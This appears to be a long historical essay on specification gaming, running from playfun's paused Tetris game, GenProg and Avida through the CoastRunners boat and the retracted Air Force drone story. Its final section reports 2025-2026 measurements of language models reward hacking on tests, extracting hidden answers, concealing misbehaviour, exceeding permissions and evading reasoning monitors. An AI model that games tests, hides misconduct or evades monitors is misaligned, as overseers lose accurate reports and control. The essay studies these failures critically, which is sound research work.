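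Playfun's own scoring leaves out the negative totals, but pausing can still score higher than pressing nothing. Suppose 30 of the 40 futures never press Start and the other ten press it once, right away. If playfun pauses now, the game stays paused in 30 futures, which earn a point each. In the other ten, the second press resumes the game and it ends, so pausing scores 30. If playfun presses nothing, the game is paused only in the ten futures that press Start, so the score is 10.

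In the next round, with the game already paused, pressing nothing scores 30 and pressing Start to resume scores 10. The stack and the falling piece haven't moved, so playing on is no more promising than it was before the pause.

Under this scoring, a frozen memory would score zero, the same as losing, so the pause probably depended on some number that kept rising. Murphy suggested this explanation for Bubble Bobble, where the music counter kept advancing. In Tetris, some orderings also seemed to follow frame counters, but he did not report which bytes changed during the pause.

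Playfun resumed Bubble Bobble because its search eventually found a sequence of inputs that saved the dinosaur. In Tetris, the next piece would end the game wherever it landed. Readers pointed out this difference in *NES-game playing AI*, an April 2013 discussion on LessWrong. One argued that playfun would have kept the game paused even if it had looked far enough ahead to complete rows.

That is true of a slightly longer search, but not of a much longer one. A player who loses at Tetris can start a new game and, if it lasts long enough, beat the old score. A search that extended that far would rate resuming above waiting, but playfun could search only 13 seconds ahead. The same limit hurt it in Pac-Man, where it ran into ghosts with 13 dots left on the first level because none of the futures it tried brought it near the dots.

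Murphy could easily have prevented the pause. In *Learnfun & Playfun* (2013), the instructions he released with the code under the name Tom 7, he suggests removing extra presses of Start from the recording, though he adds that some might consider this cheating. He also warns that if playfun pauses a lot, "it probably has no idea what it's doing". Without the pause, playfun would have lost. It needed a better measure of progress to play well.

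Hackaday's *A Deep Dive Into NES Tetris* (2014) describes a program with such a measure for the same game. It scores the result of every possible placement of a piece by several criteria. Its author set their weights by particle swarm optimization, a search in which a group of candidate settings moves towards the best ones found so far. The program looks ahead by whole pieces instead of by frames, but it can play only Tetris, whereas Murphy wanted a method that needed no knowledge of the game.

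The pause is a case of specification gaming, though nobody had written the objective by hand. Murphy chose rising numbers as a proxy for winning, learnfun selected the numbers, and playfun found a way to keep some of them rising without playing. Playfun could only press buttons, and the memory correctly recorded the state of the game, so this was not scorer tampering. One reader on LessWrong called it "wireheading", but that term describes a form of scorer tampering in which a system stimulates its own reward directly.

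### What later tellings added

Murphy describes the pause in two sentences and a picture caption. He calls it the program's "only cleverness" in Tetris and adds, "Truly, the only winning move is not to play." The joke comes from the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a military computer draws this conclusion about nuclear war. The joke encourages readers to see the pause as a decision about whether the game was worth playing. Cracked took it that way, writing that the AI "concluded" that the best move was to pause and give up.

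Playfun found the pause by trying continuations of a single game in the emulator, going back to the saved state after each one. It kept the pause because the alternatives scored worse. Some people say that the program learned to pause, but it didn't discover the pause by losing many games and changing its habits. It does learn a little as it runs, since it gives more weight to motifs that seem to help.

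A loss affected playfun's choices only if it lowered the numbers in the objective, although others say the program was trying not to lose. In other games, it gave up lives freely. In Murphy's own example from World 1-3, Mario jumped into a hole that he could easily have avoided, which contradicts The Mary Sue's claim that the program learned its player's goals, such as not falling down a bottomless hole.

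The word "forever" is also an inference. Murphy wrote that playfun didn't unpause the game, but not how long he let it run. According to his instructions, playfun never stops on its own, so someone has to end every run. The inference is reasonable because each new round presented the same choice, but it isn't certain, because the futures were partly random.

Press accounts misreported other parts of the work. Murphy didn't tell learnfun which bytes held the score, although Kotaku wrote that he had used high scores to teach his programs. He suspected that the score was in many of the Mario orderings but didn't check, so that he wouldn't be tempted to adjust the method to one game. *Can Super Mario save artificial intelligence* (Siegel, 2013) quotes a *New Yorker* passage in which the program pushes its way "to the end of the game" in titles such as Super Mario Bros. Murphy reported only limited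 success in the third level and thought that playfun probably couldn't finish the game.

### A joke conference and working code

Murphy presented the paper at SIGBOVIK, a conference held every 1 April that features spoof research. The paper is full of jokes, and its title page names the "Association for Computational Heresy" as the sponsor. Murphy evidently expected doubts, because he included the notice "This work is 100% real." Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros* repeated his assurance and found nobody who claimed it was a prank.

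The paper is better evidence than Murphy's assurance because it describes the method in enough detail for someone else to write the programs, including the settings he was embarrassed to have chosen by guesswork. He also admits to a bug that gave too much weight to orderings that were already high at the start of the recording. He found it while writing the paper and fixed it before running the other games, so it doesn't explain the failure at Tetris.

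The notes with an early copy of the code, *TASBOT* (Tom 7, 2013), are dated 10 April 2013. By the next day, Boing Boing's *Solving classic NES games computationally* (2013) had linked to the paper, the code and a video of the results. The account therefore dates from the time of the events, and it is much easier to check than Lenat's story of H59.

Even so, no independent rerun of the Tetris game is known. The contributors to the TASVideos discussion knew the emulator well, but none reported trying a rerun. At least one other programmer adapted the code to run on Linux and measured its speed, but reported no result for Tetris. Murphy continued the work himself, and the summary of his talk at the Strange Loop conference later in 2013 says that the method works on dozens of games without modification, with some results "hilariously bad".

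A rerun would need a copy of the game, a recording of somebody playing it, and probably several days of computing. It might end differently, because learnfun's orderings depend on the recording and playfun's search is partly random. If the new player pressed Start only once, playfun would have fewer chances to pause. Replaying Murphy's original button presses would be a quicker test, since the emulator would repeat the game exactly. That would confirm the game ended in a pause, but only running the search again could show how playfun arrived at it.

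## Researchers write down their own stories, 2015 to 2020

Murphy published an account of the paused Tetris game, along with the code, but most researchers who had seen a program do something similar had told only their colleagues. In 2015, people began to collect these stories, first in a forum thread and later in lists and a paper with 53 authors.

### A thread and two lists

Stuart Armstrong, who studies the risks of AI, started the thread *Examples of AI's behaving badly* on LessWrong in 2015. His examples included the Tetris program, the circling bicycle and Eurisko's self-crediting rule, and readers replied with their own. One described a program that drew up school timetables and was meant to minimize walking between two buildings a kilometer apart. As with Dantzig's vinegar, the data were wrong. Somebody had left the cafeteria out of the table of distances, and the program treated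 the missing distances as zero. It then sent students from one building to the other by way of the cafeteria, so the calculated walking distance was zero.

Readers also checked the examples. Armstrong's post included one from the space game Elite Dangerous, in which computer-controlled ships appeared with weapons the designers had never intended. One reader found an explanation by one of the game's programmers and concluded that a networking bug was the cause and that no program had learned anything. The correction is in the comments, but the post still includes the example.

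*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* includes a longer list, which Branwen offers as a replacement for the tank story. The list's sources range from journal papers to social media posts. Custard Smingleigh, for instance, connected a neural network to a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded speed and penalized hits on the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on its back. The account is first-hand but only a few sentences long.

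Other lists followed, including AI Impacts' *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* (2018), which its compilers called "highly incomplete". That April, Krakovna (2018) merged several of these lists into a master list in *Specification gaming examples in AI* and invited readers to submit more examples. To qualify, a program had to satisfy its stated objective literally without solving the designer's problem. Krakovna also wanted behaviors that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", so a simulated robot that gains speed by falling over would qualify, but not one that just walks badly.

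The list began with 30 examples. Two years later, DeepMind (2020), where Krakovna worked, put the number at around 60. A copy of the list saved in April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, also has about 60, so the list had hardly grown in four years.

Krakovna's table has separate columns for the original source and for whoever passed the story on, which makes the entries easier to trace. The one-line descriptions are less reliable. In one, Eurisko wins its tournaments with "stationary and defenseless ships", although Lenat wrote that most of the 1981 fleet was heavily armored. Another uses "game-playing agent" for the program that credited itself, which merges two separate pieces of Lenat's work.

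### Ninety submissions

Lehman and colleagues asked for first-hand anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. Lehman and colleagues took this idea from Tim Taylor, who had earlier tried to repeat Sims's work on virtual creatures. The paper came out as a preprint in March 2018, and a journal version appeared in *Artificial Life* in 2020.

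"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" calls its collection of stories "fact-checked" but gives no procedure for checking. The main safeguard seems to be that its co-authors include witnesses to the events. Some of them supplied details missing from the published record. For example, Sims's 1994 papers describe no particular bug that his creatures exploited, but the collection, which he co-authored, says that some swam at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts.

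The paper is less accurate about experiments whose researchers did not help write it. Thompson was not a co-author, and the paper exaggerates his circuit's sensitivity to temperature by saying that it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory.

### An empty list in perfect order

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. The user supplies tests, and a candidate's fitness is the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. Their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests.

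A list is in ascending order if no number in it is larger than the one after it. An empty list has no numbers, so it cannot break this rule. The table shows how four possible outputs would fare for the input 3, 1, 2.

| Output | In order? | Same numbers as the input? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 3, 1, 2 | No | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | No |
| Nothing | Yes | No |

A wrong answer can pass either check alone, but only the correct output passes both. The Lincoln researchers had apparently written only the first check. Lehman and colleagues point out that people write such tests with human programmers in mind, and a human asked to repair a sorting program would hardly think of making it return nothing.

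In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. In both cases, the researchers left a requirement out of the goal they wrote.

Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, is a co-author of the collection. For both episodes, it cites a three-page paper he published in 2013, which comes close to a contemporary report. The collection does not record who at Lincoln Laboratory saw the empty list, or when.

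### A move that used up the memory

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate course on AI at the University of Texas at Austin. It ended with a competition in which the students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry, a neural network evolved by a method earlier used for the board game Othello, often won by immediately playing a square extremely far from the center. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

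The network could output such distant squares because its output units used an exponential function, which could turn a modest signal into a very large coordinate. If the function is eˣ, a signal of 5 gives about 148 and a signal of 10 gives about 22,026. A square board 22,026 positions on a side has roughly 485 million positions, which at one byte each would take far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997. A program that stored only the occupied squares would not have run out of memory.

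Lehman and colleagues call these moves "non-existent", but they are legal on an infinite board. The network won through an environment exploit, since its success depended on how other students had written their programs. It won games without needing to play well. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what its designer wanted, as with Lenat's fleet.

The story is Miikkulainen's first-hand recollection, published 21 years after the course. The student is unnamed, and the papers that the collection cites for the story are about the evolutionary method. The collection also does not identify the opponents the network played while it was evolving. If those opponents were not already crashing, evolution could not have favored the distant move for its effect, and the move may have been a side effect of the exponential units that happened to win games.

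### A force that rolled over to zero

Also in 1997, Robert Feldt was trying to evolve control software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft quickly but smoothly. Feldt expected good solutions to take many generations to evolve, but he got nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

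He could find no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Its calculation of the force on the hook could overflow, so that a number too large for the computer to store started again from zero. If the simulator stored forces as whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, for example, a force of 65,536 would become 0, and 70,000 would become 4,464. A controller that braked gently, with a peak force of 30,000, would then appear to put more stress on the aircraft than one that nearly tore it apart with a peak force of 70,000.

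Many violent controllers would produce an overflow, which may be why one evolved so quickly. This was an environment exploit, although the same faulty calculation was also used to compute the score, much like the energy model in Punch's work on carbon.

The account leaves unclear how the simulated aircraft stopped, since it should have rolled off the end of the deck if the cable exerted no force. Lehman and colleagues say the estimated force was only sometimes zero, so the error presumably affected the measured stress without preventing the aircraft from stopping.

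Feldt later proposed using evolution to search for bugs in software, as Sims had half-jokingly suggested for simulators. Researchers have since counted Feldt's papers among the early works of search-based software engineering.

Feldt published the experiment in 1998 and is a co-author of the collection. Krakovna's list cites the 1998 paper as the original source for the overflow, but Lehman and colleagues cite it only for the experiment and give no reference for the overflow. The experiment was therefore reported at the time, while the evidence for the overflow includes at least Feldt's first-hand recollection.

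### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

Avida is software for studying evolution. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* explains that Avida's "organisms" are short programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Copying errors serve as mutations. An organism that performs certain calculations on numbers from its environment gets faster processing, so it reproduces sooner.

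Charles Ofria of Michigan State University was studying how such organisms cope with high mutation rates. To isolate that effect, he wanted to block any mutation that made an organism reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level at first, as he expected, but then began to rise.

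Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those numbers. The test deleted only fast mutants, so it let these through, and they reproduced faster than their parents once they were back in the main population.

He changed the test to supply random numbers, like those organisms received in the population. This helped, but reproduction rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the useful calculations only some of the time. Suppose 100 mutants each have an even chance of performing a calculation that doubles their rate of reproduction. The test deletes the roughly 50 that perform it and keeps the rest, whose offspring are not tested again unless they have new mutations. If the survivors and their offspring then perform the calculation half the time, they reproduce at an average of 1.5 times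 the normal rate. Relative to ordinary organisms, the 50 become 75 after one generation and about 112 after two, which more than makes up for the deletions.

Ofria finally had the system track reproduction rates along each line of descent and delete any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors. This worked because it no longer relied on how an organism behaved in a separate test.

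The deletion rule was a proxy for blocking helpful mutations, and it failed because speed in the test did not always match speed in the population. Ofria ran the experiment and described it from memory. Krakovna's list gives the original source as a 2001 paper in *Nature* that Ofria co-wrote. Lehman and colleagues cite that paper for the research on mutation rates, but don't say it reports the episode.

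### Two-thirds of a Mars crew

One entry in Branwen's list describes a planning program for a NASA mission to Mars. The program was supposed to manage food, water and electricity to maximize the total person-days that the crew survived. Its best plan was to kill two-thirds of the crew and keep the survivor alive as long as possible.

Branwen credits this story only to the username "iand675" and names no program, year, report or person at NASA. It is unclear whether iand675 worked on the program or only heard about it, so the story is best treated as untraced.

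The arithmetic is also odd, because killing two people gains nothing. Suppose three people have 900 units of supplies and each uses one unit a day. If all three live, the supplies last 300 days, which makes 900 person-days. If only one lives, they last 900 days, which is also 900 person-days, so a program might return either plan. If the base also uses one unit a day for heat and light, the objective favors keeping everyone alive, because three people last 225 days, or 675 person-days, while one person lasts 450 days, or 450 person-days.

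The plan would make sense if the program had been maximizing the number of days until the last person died. Perhaps somebody misreported the objective or left out a feature of the model that changed the result. A witness could settle this, but none is known.

Branwen's list also quotes three second-hand stories from Alex Irpan, a reinforcement learning researcher. In one, a simulated robot arm was learning to reach a point above a table. The program defined the point relative to the table, which nobody had fixed to the floor. The arm learned to hit the table so hard that the table fell over and the target landed next to the end of the arm. Irpan said he hadn't seen videos of any of these behaviors, but his own experience made them plausible to him, and readers can ask him who told him the stories.

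### What a collection can prove

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a fault is possible. If the account also explains how the fault arose, other people can look for it in their own work, for example by checking whether an empty answer would pass their tests.

Several cases together can show that fixing one loophole often leaves another. Ofria needed three versions of his safeguard. Peter Krcah evolved virtual creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached, but some grew into tall towers. He then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some evolved into long poles with a heavy top and tipped over head first, which swung the foot into the air and earned nearly ten times the previous score. Anyone who hears only about the towers may think that a better formula solved the problem.

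A collection of examples cannot show how often such things happen. Lehman and colleagues write that the number and variety of their examples suggest that surprises are common in digital evolution, and DeepMind likewise calls specification gaming common. Both may be right, but fields with very different failure rates can produce equally long lists. Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 experiments in one field go wrong in an interesting way, and 10 percent of 3,200 experiments in another field do. Researchers in each field could still report 32 cases.

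The selection favors entertaining stories. Researchers don't respond to a call for anecdotes with runs that went as planned, and Lehman and colleagues then chose about a third of the submissions they received. Krakovna's criterion excludes programs that simply performed badly. The number of entries also depends on publicity. According to a comment on *Specification gaming examples in AI*, recent attention had brought several new submissions.

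Lehman and colleagues say that papers usually report only the final, successful experiments, and that reviewers often punish authors who depart from this convention. There may therefore be many more cases than the lists contain. Two of the four categories in their paper cover solutions that were better than expected or that resembled something in biology, rather than faults.

Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, though the results would still depend on what people remember and choose to report. Experiments that report every run are better evidence. Layzell's twenty attempts to evolve an oscillator, for example, produced ten real ones, though that figure applies only to his equipment and fitness function.

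### Whether a program can cheat

People who tell these stories often describe programs as if they had motives. Lehman and colleagues write that creatures found ways to "cheat" and that Ofria's organisms were "playing dead". *The many ways AIs behave badly*, a follow-up to Armstrong's thread, says that programs played dumb on a test "so that they could get a higher score afterwards", which presents a consequence of the behavior as its purpose.

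The objection is that such words credit programs with intentions they did not have. Dennis Polis made a similar point about the tank story in a 2012 book that Branwen quotes, arguing that the network "had no idea of the intent of the enterprise". Cheating normally requires knowing what somebody wants and choosing to evade it, but Ofria's organisms needed no such knowledge. As mutations occurred, his test removed those that sped up reproduction on one fixed set of numbers, so the faster organisms that remained were the ones whose advantage did not appear on those numbers. Lehman and colleagues themselves say that evolution lacks the "foresight and intentionality" of human creativity.

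But the fault matters whatever people call it. Feldt's controller would have wrecked a real aircraft whether or not anyone said it had cheated. The language can also help designers. Irpan imagines reinforcement learning as a demon that deliberately misinterprets his reward, which he calls "a bit ridiculous" but productive. Lehman and colleagues similarly advise researchers to adopt an adversarial mindset and look for ways a program could exploit their design.

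This reply is convincing as advice on finding faults, because a designer who imagines an opponent will probably check more gaps. It does not justify using the stories as evidence about what programs want. Someone who hears that digital organisms hid their abilities from a researcher may conclude that they knew about him, but the experiment shows only that his test let certain mutants through. Krakovna's definition avoids this problem because it attributes intention only to the designer.

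## Later cases and a later legend, 2016 to 2026

Most of the stories researchers wrote down after 2015 depended on somebody's memory. Newer cases often come with more evidence, such as a video, a dated correction or a full record of what a program did. One of the best known is a boat race that the AI company OpenAI described in December 2016.

### The boat that kept circling

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a reinforcement learning agent that OpenAI had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, so it used the score as the reward.

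The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets over and over, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players. Clark and Amodei added that no boat could score as much by completing the course normally. This claim is more important than the comparison with human players, because they may have been trying to win the race instead of collecting points.

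The fault was an omission, because nothing in the score stood for finishing.

DeepMind later presented the case as reward shaping, in which an extra reward for hitting green blocks changed the best policy. OpenAI's account mentions no underlying reward for finishing. The potential-based rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell would have removed the advantage of circling if the reward for hitting blocks was added to a reward for finishing, but not if it was the only reward.

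Other retellings contain smaller errors. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), which accompanies a textbook on AI and human values, calls CoastRunners an Atari game, although OpenAI's post shows a web game. The AI Incident Database lists the timing of the risk as "post-deployment", but OpenAI was running an internal benchmark.

Anyone can correct these errors by reading the original post, which came from the company that trained the agent. A short video also shows the boat circling. This evidence is probably why many writers now use the boat where they might once have used the tanks. The story is also easy to follow, whereas Eurisko's rule H59 takes a page to explain.

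The post doesn't give the scores, the number of runs or the number of human players, so readers can't use it to check the 20 percent figure. The video proves that the boat circled, but it doesn't show how often this happened.

Clark and Amodei suggested several ways to avoid the problem. A program could imitate human players, who nearly all try to finish, or people could judge its runs. It could also work out a common-sense reward from many similar games. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough for the boat, but reported no test of this. Murphy's software had already inferred an objective from a person's play, yet it still paused Tetris. Human judges can make mistakes too. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but learned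 to hover in front of it, which fooled the person watching.

### The drone simulation that never took place

In late May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at the Royal Aeronautical Society's two-day conference in London on air combat. The society's report, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* by Robinson and Bridgewater, says he described "one simulated test" of a drone controlled by AI. In this account, the drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each attack. The drone's training had rewarded it for destroying the sites, and when the operator refused permission, it attacked the operator.

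Hamilton said that the drone "got its points by killing that threat". In the rest of his account, quoted in Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, the trainers taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

An example with invented scores shows why this sounds right. Suppose there are ten sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids half of the attacks. A drone that obeys scores 50, and one that kills the operator first scores 100. If the drone loses 60 points for killing the operator, it scores only 40 that way, but it can still score 100 by destroying the tower instead.

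The story also requires a strange design. If the drone needed the operator's approval before each attack, killing the operator or cutting the link would leave it unable to attack any more sites. It would gain only if silence counted as permission and it could fire at its own side without approval.

DroneXL (2023) reported the story on 1 June as a recent US military simulation. The society added a correction to its page the next day, nine or ten days after the talk, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. In the correction, which Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* quotes at length, Hamilton admits that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He adds, "We've never run that experiment", and states that the Air Force had not tested any armed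 AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. The Air Force also denied that the simulated attack had happened.

The only person known to have described the alleged test withdrew his account, and no document or second witness supports it, although an air force would have reasons to deny an embarrassing test. Robinson and Bridgewater noted that more than 200 delegates attended the conference, so other people should remember how he put it, but their recollections could not establish that a test took place.

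Hamilton maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, but that makes the story an argument, like Wiener's example of a machine that learned to fight a push-button war, and not evidence of what any program did. The correction doesn't name the person who thought of the scenario.

People who retold the tank story and the wolf in the snow left out a warning from an earlier version. The drone story was different because the society's own report had called it a test. Journalists who repeated this copied their source accurately, though they could have asked the Air Force first.

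Many of these outlets published the correction. The War Zone added an update to its article. PC Gamer changed its headline to *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, but the article's web address still contains the old headline, in which the drone kills its simulated operator. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* was still uncorrected in a copy saved in June 2026, which describes the episode as a test in which the drone decided to remove its operator.

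### Cheating as a measured rate

The boat and drone stories cannot show how often programs exploit their objectives. This is easier to study with language models that carry out tasks on a computer, because testers can give a model the same task many times, record what it does and count the runs in which it cheats.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published such counts in June 2025. Rogero reprints the results of an experiment in which METR varied the instructions. The task was evidently to speed up a script used in training AI models. "Reward hacking" here means getting a high score by a method the testers did not intend.

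| Instruction added to the task | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the script will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

All five rates are multiples of 5 percent, so each could come from as few as 20 runs. If so, the difference between 80 and 95 percent is only three runs and could easily be due to chance. The clearest result is that none of the instructions stopped the behavior. The rates also don't represent AI models in general, because this task produced a lot of cheating even without added instructions.

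Later counts vary widely. In early 2026 METR used a test called MirrorCode, in which a model has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Rogero reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version. Anthropic found that the same model tried 18 times to recover the answers to another test, BrowseComp, and succeeded twice.

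In June 2026 Cursor, which makes programming software, had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming tasks. The reviewer judged that in 63 percent of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Programmers routinely look up known solutions, and doing so counts as cheating here only because the test was meant to measure whether the model could work them out itself.

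These figures shouldn't be averaged, because METR's 80 percent is a share of all attempts and includes cheating that failed, while Cursor's 63 percent is a share of successes and depends on another model's judgment. Rates in ordinary use may be much lower. Transluce, a research group, searched records of people's programming sessions with AI models for cases where the model lied about its success or weakened the checks on its work. Such behavior was common, but Transluce classed it as severe in just under 2 percent of the records.

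METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that models facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which a model had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

Krakovna and colleagues warned in 2020 that better algorithms would find loopholes that poorer ones miss. Rogero's survey supports the idea that more capable models cheat in more elaborate ways, but the evidence on whether they cheat more often is mixed. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same general pattern, except for Claude. SpecBench found that more capable models cheated less.

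### One model with three time horizons

Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR summarizes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running.

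METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task disallowed. In some runs, for example, the model tried to learn about hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer.

METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored these runs. If METR counted them as failures, as it usually does, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. If it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours.

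In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model attempts four tasks ten times each and cheats more often on the longer ones.

| Human time for the task | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating | Success rate if cheating is failure | If discarded | If success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 6 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 70% |
| 32 hours | 2 | 2 | 6 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
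| 128 hours | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0% | 0% | 90% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls to 50 percent at a task length between 8 and 32 hours. If the tester discards the cheating runs, it reaches 50 percent at 32 hours, but that figure comes from only four runs. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls to 50 percent, so the estimate must be longer than the longest task tested.

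Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheating run as a failure can make the model look less capable than it is, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the run removes evidence from the tasks that matter most, and doing so left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

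Press accounts soon simplified the result. METR had written that it detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated on one particular harness, the software through which a model carries out its tasks. It also warned that the wording of the instructions could affect the rate. The Decoder wrote in the headline of *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* that the model cheats "more than any model before it". It also wrote that the model tried to cover its tracks during METR's tests. METR did report that the model concealed misbehavior, but it based this on incidents OpenAI had shared as well as its own observations.

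In November 2026, another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### What the records can and cannot settle

A record of each run lets investigators check what happened. METR could score the same runs in three ways because it knew which ones involved cheating. Nobody can check H59 this way, because Lenat published only a paragraph about it.

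Records are useful only if somebody looks at them. Rogero, citing a conference talk by Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, reports that OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal systems for over two months before a system crash in early July 2026 alerted OpenAI. Later that month, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they were given.

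Outside evaluators can report results that a company might prefer to leave out, but they often depend on the company for access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and had not changed METR's conclusions. It acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

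The hardest thing to establish is whether a model understood that its solution was unwanted. This question hardly arises for the boat, because its reward contained no information about what OpenAI wanted. But language models receive instructions in words, and many write out their reasoning before they act. In one example that Rogero quotes, an OpenAI model in training considered how to pass a test without doing the work and wrote, "Let's hack," which is hard to read as an innocent misunderstanding.

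Other records are less clear about whether models regarded what they did as cheating. Kunvar Thaman found that models gave an explicit rationale in 72 percent of the cheating episodes he studied, and he took this to suggest that they often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A model may therefore describe what it is doing without treating it as forbidden. METR's experiment with instructions is also inconclusive, because a model that cheats after being told not to may be ignoring the instruction or may not classify its method as cheating.

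Two experiments in Rogero's survey test this more directly. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, told a version of OpenAI's o3 what users wanted and what the scoring program would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favored what the program would reward, and this preference grew during training. This suggests that explaining what people want may not be enough to stop a model from cheating.

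Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling them during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this effect. Permission therefore seems to affect what models learn from cheating, although researchers do not yet understand why.

Written reasoning may also become less informative. Rogero notes that when developers train a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, the model can learn to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat. For this reason, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed. METR wrote that it might worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehavior, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

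OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The new model may be better behaved, or it may have recognized that it was being tested.

The documentation for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI as saying that this model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. These findings concern a later model, so they do not show that GPT-6 Astra recognized the earlier test. METR had written in June that outsiders cannot rule out this kind of evasion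 with an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.
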